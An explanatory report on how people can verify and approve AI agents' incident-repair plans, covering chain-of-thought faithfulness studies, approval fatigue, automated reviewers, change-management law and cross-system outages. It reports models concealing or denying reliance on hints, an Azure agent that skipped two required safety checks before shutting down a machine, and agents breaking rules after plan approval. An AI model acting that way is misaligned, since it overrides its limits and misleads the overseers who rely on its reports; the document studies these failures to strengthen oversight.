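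In one common test, a researcher asks the model a question, then asks it again with a hint in the prompt that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer and its reasoning never mentions the hint, the reasoning has left out a real cause of the answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues ran this test on reasoning models in 2025. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), models trained with reinforcement learning often disclosed their reliance on a hint less than 20% of the time. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes cases in which models used a hint but denied seeing one. *Opening the Black Box* (2026) reports that models also make up derivations for answers they have been given.

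Something similar could easily happen during an incident. Suppose an engineer writes in the team's chat, "I bet it's the new release," and the agent reads the message along with the logs. The agent then blames release 42, citing error counts and timestamps. The engineer takes the diagnosis as independent confirmation, although the agent may have mostly repeated the engineer's guess and added evidence to it.

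Other experiments alter the reasoning itself to see whether the answer changes. Researchers have cut chains of thought short, inserted mistakes into them and reworded them (*Lie to Me*, 2026). According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), the answer often stays the same, so it can't have depended on the written steps.

The reasoning behind a diagnosis may be more faithful than the hint tests suggest. *Lie to Me* cites a study that found three reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, much more faithful than models without reasoning training, although the study used only hints about what the user believed. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work showing that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer. A model can often answer a multiple-choice question without writing out its reasoning, but it probably can't trace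 a fault through dozens of log queries that way. However, the paper also notes that models can continue writing long after they have reached an answer, so the later part of a long investigation may have had no influence on the conclusion.

Researchers are also trying to detect unfaithful reasoning directly. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He et al., 2026) tracks how ideas emerge inside a model as it writes each word, and trains a classifier on the result. Across four datasets, the classifier's balanced accuracy was 28.4% better than that of a language model used as a judge. But the method needs access to the model's internal calculations, which a company that rents a commercial model usually doesn't have.

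None of these experiments involved repair plans, but they give a good reason not to treat an agent's account of its own reasoning as evidence. An explanation should point to facts that the approver can check without trusting the model. If the agent claims that release 42 is leaking connections, for example, it should cite query 9, which counts the connections each service holds and which the approver can run again. If the agent invented or misread the count, the second run will show it. The record of the query should come from the monitoring software, not from the agent's summary.

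Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automated reviewer for the actions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Including them made the reviewer worse at spotting actions that went beyond what the user had asked for. Without the tool output, however, the reviewer can't check whether the agent looked up the name of a target or made it up. Choosing the wrong target is a common mistake in repairs, so a human approver needs to see that output.

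Checkable evidence can still mislead if the agent chooses what to show. An agent that has run 40 queries can support a wrong diagnosis by showing accurate results from only three. The table for step A therefore includes the reporting job, the strongest alternative explanation for the failure.

### When explanations improve decisions

An approver could have a faithful explanation and still make a poor decision. Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that an explanation's faithfulness hardly matters for an individual decision, and that an explanation helps only if it makes the AI's answer easier to verify.

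Fok and Weld's main example is a maze. A person has to decide whether to believe an AI's claim that a route exists from the entrance to the exit. Without an explanation, the person must trust the AI or solve the maze. If the AI highlights its route, the person can follow it in seconds and see whether it crosses a wall. Fok and Weld compare this to a class of problems in computer science whose solutions may take very long to find but are quick to check.

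To test the idea, they collected 29 results from earlier experiments and checked whether people working with the AI did better than either the people or the AI alone. In 24 cases, they judged that the explanation didn't help people verify the answer. Most of these explanations listed the features that influenced the AI, such as the words in a review that made it look fake. In 21 of the 24 cases, the combination did no better than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. In the other three, the combination did better, but people did just as well when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. In the remaining five cases, which included the maze and trivia questions, the explanation did help people verify the answer, and the combination did better than either alone in all five.

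The pattern is striking, but there are only five positive results, and Fok and Weld sorted the explanations themselves in a paper arguing for this pattern. The measure is also strict, since an explanation could help a person do better without making the person and the AI together outperform a very accurate AI alone. Some experiments found such improvements, but Fok and Weld reply that the AI in those studies was far better than the people, so the explanations may simply have persuaded them to accept its answers.

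An explanation that persuades people without helping them check the AI's answer is dangerous when that answer is wrong. Fok and Weld cite studies in which adding an explanation increased people's trust, in one case regardless of the explanation's quality. People who saw the AI's explanation before forming their own view also tended to anchor on it. The shop could reduce this anchoring by showing the approver the alert and the main measurements before the agent's diagnosis.

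It is easier to verify that a repair can work than that it won't cause problems elsewhere. A successful test order is good evidence that release 41 can save that kind of order. Showing that the restart won't affect any other service is much harder, because no single example can establish that, though one can disprove it. A dependency list helps, but the approver then has to trust that it is complete.

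*Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which people judged plans for a problem written in PDDL, the formal planning language. Explanations from a language model helped them judge the plans more accurately but did little to change how much they trusted the planner. This is what one would want from an explanation, but the study was preliminary, and a formal puzzle is easier to check than a live system.

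In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026), users could ask a language model about a plan and its alternatives. They rated this interface clearly higher than a basic one. They also seemed to reach an acceptable plan in fewer steps, but this was only a trend. A team that asks its engineers whether they like the explanations will therefore learn little about whether their decisions have improved.

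People can also miss a visible fault. The user study in *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) tested agents that write a plan for an everyday task and then carry it out, with different amounts of user involvement. Some of the users who were involved didn't notice that the agent had picked an itinerary that conflicted with their instructions. The paper suggests that plausible plans can mislead people into trusting the result, and Step A is plausible in the same way.

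### Approval fatigue

A person who approves plans all day may stop reading them. This approval fatigue adds to automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion without checking it. Both are hard to measure in IT operations, but coding agents prompt users for permission so often that good data now exist.

Claude Code used to ask users for approval before running most commands. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. To test attention directly, a research firm had 1,053 paid software testers work with the agent and replaced one request in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50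 or more requests.

Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. People caught only six that it missed, so requiring both to approve each command would have raised the catch rate by about half a percentage point and interrupted everybody.

These figures call for some caution because Anthropic published them to justify making automated review the default, and the testers had nothing of their own at stake in the test environment. More importantly, the testers saw only a single command, with no list of assumptions or evidence. An engineer reviewing a well-prepared repair plan might do much better, but nobody has tested this.

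People seem to read whole plans more closely than individual commands. In the same report, Claude Code users reject 39% of whole plans, compared with 3% of individual commands. These rejections show that users are willing to turn down a plan, but not how many dangerous plans they catch, since a user may reject a plan only because they wanted something different.

Too many approval requests also lead people to turn off permission checks. By June 2026, nearly half of active Claude Code command-line users had written rules that let some shell commands run without approval. Nearly all of these users had at least one rule broad enough to allow almost any command, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off. If a team requires approval for every step of every repair, its engineers will probably look for similar shortcuts.

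### How operators divide the work

The most detailed accounts of human review in operations come from companies that sell the agents they describe, so they are better evidence of how teams organise review than of how well it works.

The Amazon team that runs the service behind Kiro, the company's coding agent, uses Kiro to investigate its own incidents. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an alarm at 2:33 on a Sunday morning, when a model's responses began to stall midway. Less than 14 minutes later, the agent had posted a diagnosis with a recommended next action. It had narrowed the cause to a software bug or a problem with adding capacity, and it left the choice of which to pursue to the engineer, who replied with one sentence.

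Several features of this system fit the research on explanation, whether or not the team had it in mind. Every claim the agent posts links to the query that produced it, so the engineer can check it without reading the agent's reasoning. For ambiguous judgements, the team asks models from three companies and treats disagreement as a sign that more evidence is needed. Reading accounts for 96.9% of the agent's tool calls. The agent increasingly drafts repairs too, but a person must review each one.

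Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent works at a much larger scale. *The Agent that investigates itself* (sanchitmehta, 2026) reports that it handles tens of thousands of investigations a week for Microsoft's own services and outside customers. *How we build and use Azure SRE Agent with agentic workflows* (AbdulAziz, 2026) reports that it handled more than 35,000 incidents autonomously within Microsoft in nine months, and that in one product group 89% of engineers' responses to its diagnoses were positive. The incident count doesn't separate investigations from repairs, and an engineer can respond positively to a diagnosis that later proves wrong.

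In *Stop restricting the agent. Start restricting its environment*, Mehta (2026) describes a setup in which the agent may read freely, a person must approve every change, and the system blocks deletions altogether. The team also reports an earlier failure. It had told the agent to complete five safety checks before shutting down and releasing a virtual machine, but the agent lost access to the logging service after finishing only three. The agent recalled a similar case in which the shutdown had been safe, and went ahead. Nobody could object, because the approval rule didn't cover the path the action took.

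As a result, Microsoft now thinks that a person should approve "the operation, its target, and its evidence", not just a command. It is building a separate program to score each action on all three. Low-risk actions with up-to-date evidence would run unattended, while those with weak evidence or a critical target would wait for a person. Such a rule would have stopped the shutdown because two checks were missing. The team says this part of its design is unsettled.

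An approval button alone adds little protection. In February 2026, Microsoft demonstrated its agent repairing a web application that could no longer reach its database. The agent turned on public access to the database server and added a firewall rule, with "just approval clicks" from the operator. That fix may have been correct in the demonstration, where the fault was that public access had been turned off, but in the shop it would be step C.

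Other companies put the human decision at a different point. AWS has published a sample system in which one agent investigates and a second edits the configuration files. Programs then check the edit's syntax, how many files it changes and whether any of them are off-limits. A person only has to approve a pull request, a page that shows the proposed edit line by line. The page also includes the first agent's reasoning, which the reviewer should check against the edit and the original incident. At the software company LaunchDarkly, a second agent rechecks the evidence and the plan against the original alert, and passes any plan it rejects to a person.

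### Fewer approvals with better support

These accounts and Anthropic's experiment favour asking people for approval less often and giving them more information when they are asked. Mehta argues that if a person has to click to approve every change, they are still operating the system, just through a new interface. People also pay less attention as requests repeat, so each unnecessary request makes them less likely to read the next important one carefully.

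A filter could greatly reduce the number of actions a person has to review. As a rough calculation, suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 50 are dangerous. In Anthropic's earlier tests, its automated reviewer blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and missed 17% of dangerous ones. At those rates, it would stop about 42 dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones. If it sent all of these to a person, that person would have 82 decisions to make instead of 10,000, and much more reason to pay attention, because about half would involve a dangerous action. If people instead reviewed all 10,000 and caught 13.6% of the dangerous ones, as in the experiment, they would stop about seven.

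The same calculation is also an argument against relying on the filter, because about eight dangerous actions would run without anyone seeing them, and even one deletion of a production database may be unacceptable. The 17% also comes from only 52 real cases. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Anthropic says that switching to automated review is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully. It has made automated review the default, but still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

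Approving the plan once instead of step by step has a different weakness. Mehta points out that everything after the approval then runs unchecked. He et al. found the same problem in tests of *Soteria*, where agents with verified plans still broke rules while carrying them out. An approval should therefore cover specific actions, targets and conditions, and software should stop the plan if any of them changes. The approver then has fewer decisions to make, and the agent still has no permission to improvise.

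Fewer approvals also make each one more important, and an organisation may have little practice at responding when one goes wrong. In the survey Faye reports, only 4 of the 25 leaders had tested an AI incident scenario, and 11 admitted gaps in their ability to reconstruct what an agent had done. An approver who rarely sees a dangerous plan may also fail to recognise one. A team could measure this by occasionally inserting a faulty plan into the queue, as Anthropic did with commands in its experiment, and recording whether anyone rejects it.

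For the shop, programs can do most of this filtering before anyone is paged. They can reject step C because of its address range and step D because it has no undo, so neither needs a human decision in its present form. Step A can wait for the test order, whose result would rule it out. The approver would then only need to consider step B and ask the warehouse team whether it can stop work for 40 seconds.

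## What laws and standards require before a change

In some organisations, the law also governs who may approve step B and what has to happen first. Most of the relevant rules concern changes to computer systems and apply equally whether an engineer or an AI agent wrote the plan. Rules about AI itself cover far fewer repairs, and the most demanding of them don't apply yet.

### Rules about changes

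The US standards agency NIST publishes a catalogue of security controls called SP 800-53, which federal agencies must apply and many companies adopt voluntarily. Its control CM-3, reproduced in CSF Tools' *CM-3*, covers the approval of changes, and CM-4 the analysis of their impact.

In the EU, banks, insurers, payment companies and other financial firms must follow the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774* (2024) contains DORA's technical standards on managing changes. The NIS2 directive covers cybersecurity in many other sectors. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024) sets out NIS2's detailed requirements for cloud providers, data centres, managed service providers, online marketplaces and several other digital businesses.

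| | NIST SP 800-53 | DORA standards | NIS2 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks before the change | Analyse the impact on security and privacy (CM-4); test the change if the system is rated moderate or high impact (CM-3(2)) | Verify that the change meets security requirements, test it, and assess its effect on existing security measures (Art. 17(1)(a), (c) and (h)) | Test the change and assess its potential impact, based on the organisation's risk assessment (Annex, 6.4.2) |
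| Approver | Whoever the organisation designates (CM-3) | A function independent of those that request and carry out the change (Art. 17(1)(b)) | None named |
| Records | The decision and the change, for a period the organisation sets (CM-3) | Purpose, scope, timeline and expected outcomes (Art. 17(1)(d)); logs protected against tampering (Art. 12(2)) | Documentation of the change (Annex, 6.4.2) |

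NIST requires more of systems whose failure could do more damage. For high-impact systems, CM-3(1) requires an automated gate that blocks a change until the designated approvals arrive. CM-4(1) requires the organisation to examine changes to these systems in a separate test environment. The assessment points in grokify's *CM* list several problems to look for, including incompatibility, the fault in step A. CM-4(2), quoted in The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-53 Rev 5 MODERATE CM-4(2): Impact Analyses*, requires a check that the affected security controls still work as intended after a change to a moderate- or high-impact system.

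DORA's standards are the strictest about approval. If an on-call engineer directs an agent that writes and carries out a plan, the engineer belongs to the function requesting the change, so the engineer's own approval probably doesn't satisfy Article 17. Approval by a second agent run by the same team probably doesn't either. Recital 14 also calls for firms to identify each person and each system that uses their information. An agent should therefore have its own account, because a log that shows only the engineer's name can't distinguish the engineer's actions from the agent's.

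The NIS2 rules are looser. Recital 5 acknowledges that very small businesses may struggle to separate conflicting duties, and suggests closer management oversight or more logging instead. The rules would cover the invented shop only if it let other traders sell on its site, and even then a small marketplace would usually be exempt. If the rules did apply, step C would break them even if the shop had tested it well, because point 6.7.2(c) of the annex requires controls that prevent network traffic the business doesn't need.

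These rules fit step D least well, although it is the most destructive of the four. Article 17 covers changes to "software, hardware, firmware components, systems, or security parameters", the NIS2 annex covers changes to software, hardware and configuration, and CM-3 covers configuration changes. Deleting messages from a queue changes none of these in the ordinary sense, so a team could argue that it needs no change approval at all. A DORA firm would still be accountable for the loss under Article 11(2)(i), which requires measures to prevent data loss but doesn't prescribe a review before each deletion. An organisation that uses agents should therefore define "change" in its own procedures to include deleting data.

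### Emergency changes

Remediation usually takes place during an incident, when there may be no time for the normal procedure. Article 17(1)(f) of DORA's standards requires emergency-change procedures with "adequate safeguards", and Article 17(1)(g) requires firms to document, re-evaluate, assess and approve emergency changes after making them. Approval can therefore follow the repair. The article doesn't define an emergency or the safeguards, and it leaves unclear whether testing can also wait.

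The NIS2 rules apply the ordinary procedures to emergency changes too. If an emergency makes it impossible to follow them, point 6.4.3 requires the organisation to record the result of the change and explain why it couldn't follow the procedures. This exception may be narrower for a team with automated checks, because a claim that there was no time to assess a firewall rule is much weaker when the checks take only seconds than when an engineer has to do the assessment by hand.

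CM-3 itself has no emergency exception. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CM-3* reproduces NIST's discussion of the control, which includes unscheduled changes and vulnerability repairs and mentions change advisory boards as one way to approve changes. An older version, preserved in Open Security Architecture's *CM-03 Configuration Change Control*, explicitly applied the same process to emergency changes and made a successful security analysis part of the approval. Because a board can't usually meet in the middle of the night, an organisation needs to decide in advance who can approve a repair at short notice.

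Reviewing a repair the next morning makes sense for step A, which the shop can undo, but not for step D, which it can't. Neither DORA's Article 17 nor the NIS2 provisions on change management distinguish reversible emergency changes from irreversible ones. A DORA firm could add this distinction to its "adequate safeguards" by letting repairs with a tested rollback run before approval and requiring prior approval for irreversible repairs.

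Security patches have additional rules. Point 6.6.1 of the NIS2 annex requires organisations to apply patches within a reasonable time and test them before they reach production. Under point 6.6.2, they may skip a patch whose disadvantages outweigh its benefits if they document why. This gives an overloaded team a lawful alternative to installing untested patches, but it leaves the known security flaw open. Article 10(4) of DORA's standards also requires testing, emergency patching procedures, deadlines, and a procedure for escalating missed deadlines.

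### The example plan under DORA

Suppose the shop's checkout belongs to a licensed payment company, so DORA applies. The standards require procedures with certain elements but don't prescribe forms. One reasonable file for the plan would contain the following.

| Document | Provision | Content for the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Change description | Art. 17(1)(d) | Purpose, scope, timeline and expected outcome of each step |
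| Security assessment | Art. 17(1)(a) and (h) | Step C exposes the database to the internet, so it fails |
| Test results | Art. 16(2) and 17(1)(c) | A test order through release 41; a rehearsed restart with the warehouse connected |
| Permission to use real data in the test | Art. 16(5) and (6) | Needed if the test database holds customers' data that nobody has anonymised |
| Firewall approval | Art. 13(h) | Sign-off on step C by whoever holds that role |
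| Fall-back procedure | Art. 17(1)(e) | Redeploy release 42; reset the connection limit; none exists for step D |
| Independent approval | Art. 17(1)(b) | A decision from outside the team that runs checkout and its agent |
| Log of the change | Art. 12(2) | Each action and its time, protected against alteration |
| Emergency review | Art. 17(1)(g) | Needed if any step runs before approval |

The review bundle for step B already contains much of this material, but it lacks a timeline and an independent approver's decision.

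Teams can easily overlook the need for permission to use real data. The test order for step A would run on a copy of today's database, but Article 16(5) allows test environments to store production data only if it is anonymised, pseudonymised or randomised. Article 16(6) permits exceptions for specific tests and limited periods, but the relevant function has to approve them, and the firm has to report them to its risk managers. A team that waits until an incident to request an exception may spend all night getting approval for a three-minute test. It could instead keep an anonymised copy with the current table layout. An empty database with the same layout would expose the fault in step A, but it couldn't be used to rehearse the load in step B.

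### Rules about AI

The EU's AI Act applies its main rules on record-keeping, transparency and human oversight only to systems it classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires these systems to log events automatically, and Articles 19 and 26(6) require the provider and the deployer (the organisation using the system) to keep the logs they control for at least six months. An agent's evidence trace could form part of this record. Article 13 requires the provider to design the system so that deployers can interpret its output, and to supply instructions that cover its limitations.

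Under Article 14, the people who oversee the system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, remain aware of automation bias, override the system's output and stop it. Article 26(2) requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The 2026 amendments didn't change the wording of any of these articles.

Whether an operations agent is high-risk depends mainly on its purpose. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that Annex III of the EU AI Act includes AI used as a safety component in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) redefined "safety component" in Article 3(14) as a component whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. The new Article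 6(1a) excludes AI used solely for aspects of service efficiency, automation or performance optimisation unrelated to safety, but under Article 6(1b) such a system is still included if its failure would endanger health and safety.

The shop's agent would almost certainly not be high-risk, because an online shop isn't critical digital infrastructure and a failed checkout doesn't injure anyone. An agent that controls fire alarms in a cloud provider's data centre probably would be high-risk, since recital 55 of the original Act lists such control systems as an example of a safety component. An agent that repairs the network carrying emergency calls is harder to classify. Its provider may describe its purpose as keeping the service available, but a bad repair could stop someone from calling an ambulance. Article 6(1b) seems to cover that case.

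The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) state that human involvement doesn't prevent a system from being high-risk, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas, so adding an approval button wouldn't change that classification. The draft appeared on 19 May, seven weeks before Parliament and the Council signed the new definition. The compliance company Secure Privacy reports that the Commission intends to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

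The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm COBALT. They delayed the high-risk duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. For AI in products such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. Under the revised Article 111(2), systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Companies replace the models in their agents every few months, so they will need to know whether a new model counts as a significant design change.

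Article 4 already applies to the shop. It requires every organisation that uses AI to take measures to help its staff understand AI, although the amended version doesn't require any particular level of knowledge. Training approvers to recognise stale assumptions would be a sensible way to comply.

Official guidance on agents is newer and mostly voluntary. In August 2025, NIST proposed adapting its SP 800-53 controls to several uses of AI, with separate versions for single agents and groups of agents. These would add to the existing rules on changes, not replace them. In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, its Australian counterpart and other agencies published joint principles for AI in operational technology, the equipment that runs factories and utilities. The agencies advise operators to keep people responsible for safety and to plan for AI failures. Both documents apply more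 to how an organisation sets up an agent than to how it judges a particular repair plan.

### What the rules leave open

None of these rules on changes sets a minimum accuracy for a check. Article 16(2) of DORA's standards ties the amount of testing to how critical the system is, and the NIS2 rules tie it to the organisation's own risk assessment. A firm that relied on pattern-matching rules that miss some of what they should catch, like the set Yang tested, could still claim to have carried out a "verification" under Article 17(1)(a). A supervisor might reject that argument after an outage, but the firm has no set figure to aim for beforehand. Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate, but it doesn't set a number either.

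Whether an automated gate can count as approval is more contested. CM-3 and Article 17 require approval but don't specify that a person must give it for each change. An organisation could argue that its risk managers approve a whole class of repairs when they write the gate's rules, and the gate only applies their decision. That argument is reasonable for a narrow class, such as returning a service to a version that has passed a test order on the current tables. It is weak if the team that runs the agent can also edit the gate, because the approving function is then no longer independent. It is weaker still for step B, where somebody has to weigh 40 seconds of lost warehouse work against a broken checkout. For a high-risk system, Article 14 of the AI Act requires effective human oversight, but not human approval of every action.

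The rules contain even less about explanations. Article 17(1)(d) requires a firm to document a change's purpose, scope, timeline and expected outcomes. The poor explanation of step A, which described the rollback as "a standard, low-risk fix", gives a purpose and an expected outcome, and adding a start time would nearly meet the requirement. The firm wouldn't have to name the alternatives, cite the evidence or admit that nobody had checked the table layout. The AI Act doesn't require this either. Article 13 concerns how interpretable a system is in general, and Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that affect them, excludes critical infrastructure.

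## Why plans that span many different systems are hard to verify

Step A of the shop's plan rolls checkout back from release 42 to release 41. Kubernetes, which runs the checkout servers, confirms that release 41 exists, starts normally and responds to health checks. The database's checks show that its tables are intact and its standby copy is up to date. All these results are correct, but the rollback still breaks checkout because release 41 can't use the new tables.

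### Why separate passes don't add up to a joint pass

Whether checkout works depends on a combination of two facts.

| | Old table layout | New table layout |
|---|---|---|
| Release 41 | Saves orders | Can't save orders |
| Release 42 | Can't save orders | Saves orders |

A check inside Kubernetes can establish which release runs, and a check inside the database can establish which layout the database uses. Neither check would reject the plan, because release 41 works with one of the layouts and the new layout works with one of the releases. Stricter checks of either system wouldn't help, since even a formal proof about each one would not cover whether this release and this layout work together.

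The shop's original failure followed the same pattern. At 02:04, checkout held 150 database connections, the warehouse 30 and the reporting job 20. If each team had a rule that its own service must stay below 200, all three would have passed, even though together they were using all 200 connections.

Systems that each behave correctly by their own specifications can still fail because of how they fit together. *Fail through the Cracks* (Tang, Bhandari and colleagues, 2023) calls these cross-system interaction failures and attributes 11 of 55 outages at Google, Microsoft and Amazon to them. The 11 outages lasted from ten minutes to 19 hours. The count depends partly on the researchers' judgement because operators' public reports often omit details.

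For separate checks to add up, each system needs a written statement of what it relies on and what it provides. Computer scientists call this assume-guarantee reasoning. For steps A and B, the statements might be:

| System | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Checkout, release 41 | Old table layout; database accepts connections | Holds at most 70 connections |
| Warehouse | No interruption longer than 10 seconds | Holds at most 30 connections |
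| Reporting | Database accepts connections | Holds at most 20 connections |
| Database | Clients hold at most 200 connections in total | New table layout; accepts connections, except for 40 seconds during a restart |

A joint check tests whether each assumption follows from the other systems' guarantees. The database's assumption follows because 70 + 30 + 20 = 120. Step A fails because release 41 assumes the old layout, but the database guarantees the new one. Step B fails because a 40-second restart breaks the warehouse's assumption.

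Some of these statements depend on each other. The database accepts connections only if its clients stay within the limit, and a client may behave as promised only if the database accepts its connections. This circular reasoning is sound if both guarantees hold at the start and each one holds at the next moment whenever the other has held up to now, because both then hold indefinitely by induction. But an incident can mean that the guarantees don't hold when the repair starts. With all 200 connections in use, the database isn't accepting new ones, so the shop would first have to show that the repair returns the systems to a state where both guarantees hold.

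### No common description of success and failure

Plans that span many systems are hard to verify partly because each system defines success differently. Kubernetes reports success when the new copies of a program are running, a firewall when it has stored a rule, and a queue when it has accepted a message. All three can report success while customers are still unable to pay. Xu and Sun (2024), in *Cross-System Interaction Failures*, point out that few formal descriptions of the interfaces between systems exist, so a checker usually has no way to translate one system's terms into another's.

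The same number can mean different things on the two sides of an interface. In one of Tang and colleagues' cases, the storage system HDFS reported the size of compressed files as −1. The data-processing program Spark required sizes to be zero or more, so its jobs failed on valid files. In a Google outage, a monitor that was no longer registered reported zero usage for the system that manages user identities. The quota system treated the zero as a real measurement and cut the identity system's resources, which disrupted Gmail and YouTube.

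Systems also differ in what they count as a failure. *Gray Failure*, a paper on large cloud systems, explains that failure detectors may register nothing while applications are already having problems. Fallbacks can miss failures in the same way. AWS designed its support site to bypass an account-data service whenever that service failed to respond successfully. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), during an outage in October 2025 the service returned invalid answers instead of failing, so the bypass didn't start and the site turned away legitimate customers.

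A checker can also rely on the wrong description. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released an update that crashed its customers' Windows computers. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between two parts of its software. A definitions file specified 21 inputs for a new type of detection rule, but the code on customers' computers supplied only 20. The program that validated updates was also written for 21, so it passed a rule that used the 21st. Computers that received the rule crashed when they tried to read a value that didn't exist.

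The mismatch had existed since February and had gone undetected through several other checks. The 12 automated test cases, a stress test and the first updates sent to customers all had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the 21st position. None of them needed the missing value, so repeated passes added little assurance. CrowdStrike describes the validator's mistake as a logic error. In the notation E(P, R, M), the environment model M was wrong.

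Conventional automation, not an AI agent, caused this outage and the others in this section. But an agent's repair plan crosses the same kinds of interface, and during an emergency it may get less testing than a commercial update.

### Uncertain starting states

When the starting state is known, a checker such as VAL can check a plan one action at a time. *On the Complexity of HTN Plan Verification* notes that this takes polynomial time, meaning the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The paper proves that checking becomes NP-complete if the plan must also follow a hierarchical procedure, in which large tasks break into smaller ones. No known method solves NP-complete problems quickly in every case.

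A plan that spans many systems usually starts with some facts unknown. Each unknown yes-or-no fact can double the number of possible starting states, so *n* of them allow up to 2ⁿ, or 1,048,576 for twenty facts. *Compiling Uncertainty Away in Conformant Planning Problems with Bounded Width* (Palacios and Geffner, 2009) defines a plan as conformant if it is valid from every possible starting state. If the shop doesn't know which of two table layouts its database has, step A fails in one of the two possible starting states, so it isn't conformant.

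*A Logic Programming Approach to Knowledge-State Planning* establishes how hard it is to check a given plan under this kind of uncertainty. *Some Results on the Complexity of Planning with Incomplete Information* (Haslum and Jonsson, 1999) establishes how hard it is to find a plan when nobody can observe the state while the plan runs.

| Task | Worst-case difficulty |
|---|---|
| Check a plan from a known starting state | Polynomial time |
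| Check a plan from every possible starting state, when it is easy to tell whether an action has a legal outcome | co-NP-complete |
| The same check, when even that can be hard to tell | Π₂ᴾ-complete |
| Find a plan that works from every possible starting state | EXPSPACE-complete |

The second row is the most relevant to repairs. "Co-NP-complete" means that a single starting state from which a plan fails is a short disproof of the plan, but there may be no short proof that a good plan has no such state. In the third row, even confirming a suspected counterexample can require a difficult search. The planner's task, in the last row, is harder still and can require exponential memory.

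These are worst cases, and many actual problems are easier. Fang, Zhan and colleagues use a logic solver to search for a starting state from which the plan fails, instead of trying every state in turn (*Improvements to the Generate-and-Complete Approach to Conformant Planning*). Their planner solved 989 of 1,179 benchmark problems, compared with 784 for the best earlier one.

A checker can also simplify the problem by marking each fact as true, false or unknown and ignoring how the unknown facts are related. Palacios and Geffner explain that checking then takes polynomial time again and never accepts a bad plan, although it rejects some good ones. Suppose the shop knows that the backlog is in either the main queue or the holding queue, but not which. Moving everything from the main queue to the holding queue puts the backlog in the holding queue either way. The simplified checker marks both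 locations as unknown, so it can't reach that conclusion and rejects the plan. For a repair, rejecting a good plan is usually better than accepting a bad one, though it may delay recovery.

Plans can also remove uncertainty themselves. In an example from Fang and colleagues, a robot has to reach the centre of a five-by-five grid from an unknown starting square. It moves left four times and up four times, which takes it to the top left corner from any square, and then right twice and down twice to the centre. Similarly, the shop can set the connection limit to 400 instead of raising it by 200, which gives the right limit whether or not an earlier attempt succeeded.

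Wrong information is more dangerous than missing information because it may cause the checker to leave the real starting state out of the starting states it considers. If a plan relies on 20 independent sources and each is right 99% of the time, the chance that all are right is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. Nearly one plan in five would start from at least one false fact, although not every false fact would matter. To raise the chance that all are right to 99%, each source would have to be right 99.95% of the time. Sources that copy from the same inventory tend to be wrong together. This makes the chance that all are right higher than 82%, but it also makes comparing the sources less likely to reveal an error.

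### Outdated checks

A check can be right when it runs and wrong by the time somebody acts on it. The AWS outage of October 2025 began this way, in the automation that manages internet addresses for the database service DynamoDB. One program, the Planner, regularly produces a new plan that lists which servers should receive traffic. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, work independently to put the latest plan into effect by updating DNS, the system that translates names into addresses. AWS reports this sequence:

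1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in place. The check passed, and the Enactor began updating a list of addresses.
2. It ran into unusually long delays. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans.
3. A second Enactor applied one of the newer plans to every address and started a clean-up, which deletes plans that are much older than the one just applied.
4. The first Enactor reached DynamoDB's main address for the region and replaced the newer plan with its old one. It didn't repeat its check.
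5. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now in use, and DynamoDB's main address no longer led anywhere.

The deletion also left the records in a state that no Enactor could repair, so engineers had to step in. They restored the DNS information after two hours and 37 minutes, but knock-on failures in other services lasted until the following afternoon. The first Enactor's check and the clean-up rule were both sensible in normal conditions, but together they were safe only if updates finished quickly, and nothing enforced this.

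A check can also come too early. In the Azure Front Door outage of 29 October 2025, servers crashed only after passing their health checks. Microsoft's first review, quoted by InfoQ (2025), described a breakdown in the mechanisms meant to block bad changes. Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla (2025) later explained in *Azure Front Door* that changes made across two versions of the management software had produced incompatible data, which those mechanisms missed because it caused crashes only during a later clean-up task. Since the rollout seemed successful, the system also saved the faulty configuration as its "last known good" copy, which compromised the rollback.

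Microsoft had a similar problem on 30 September 2026, during an update to the gateways that connect customers' networks to its cloud. Azure reports that gateways counted as healthy before they had reloaded their configuration. The update then moved on to each gateway's backup, and some customers lost both. After about 30 minutes, the affected gateways loaded locally stored copies of their configuration, and the connections returned.

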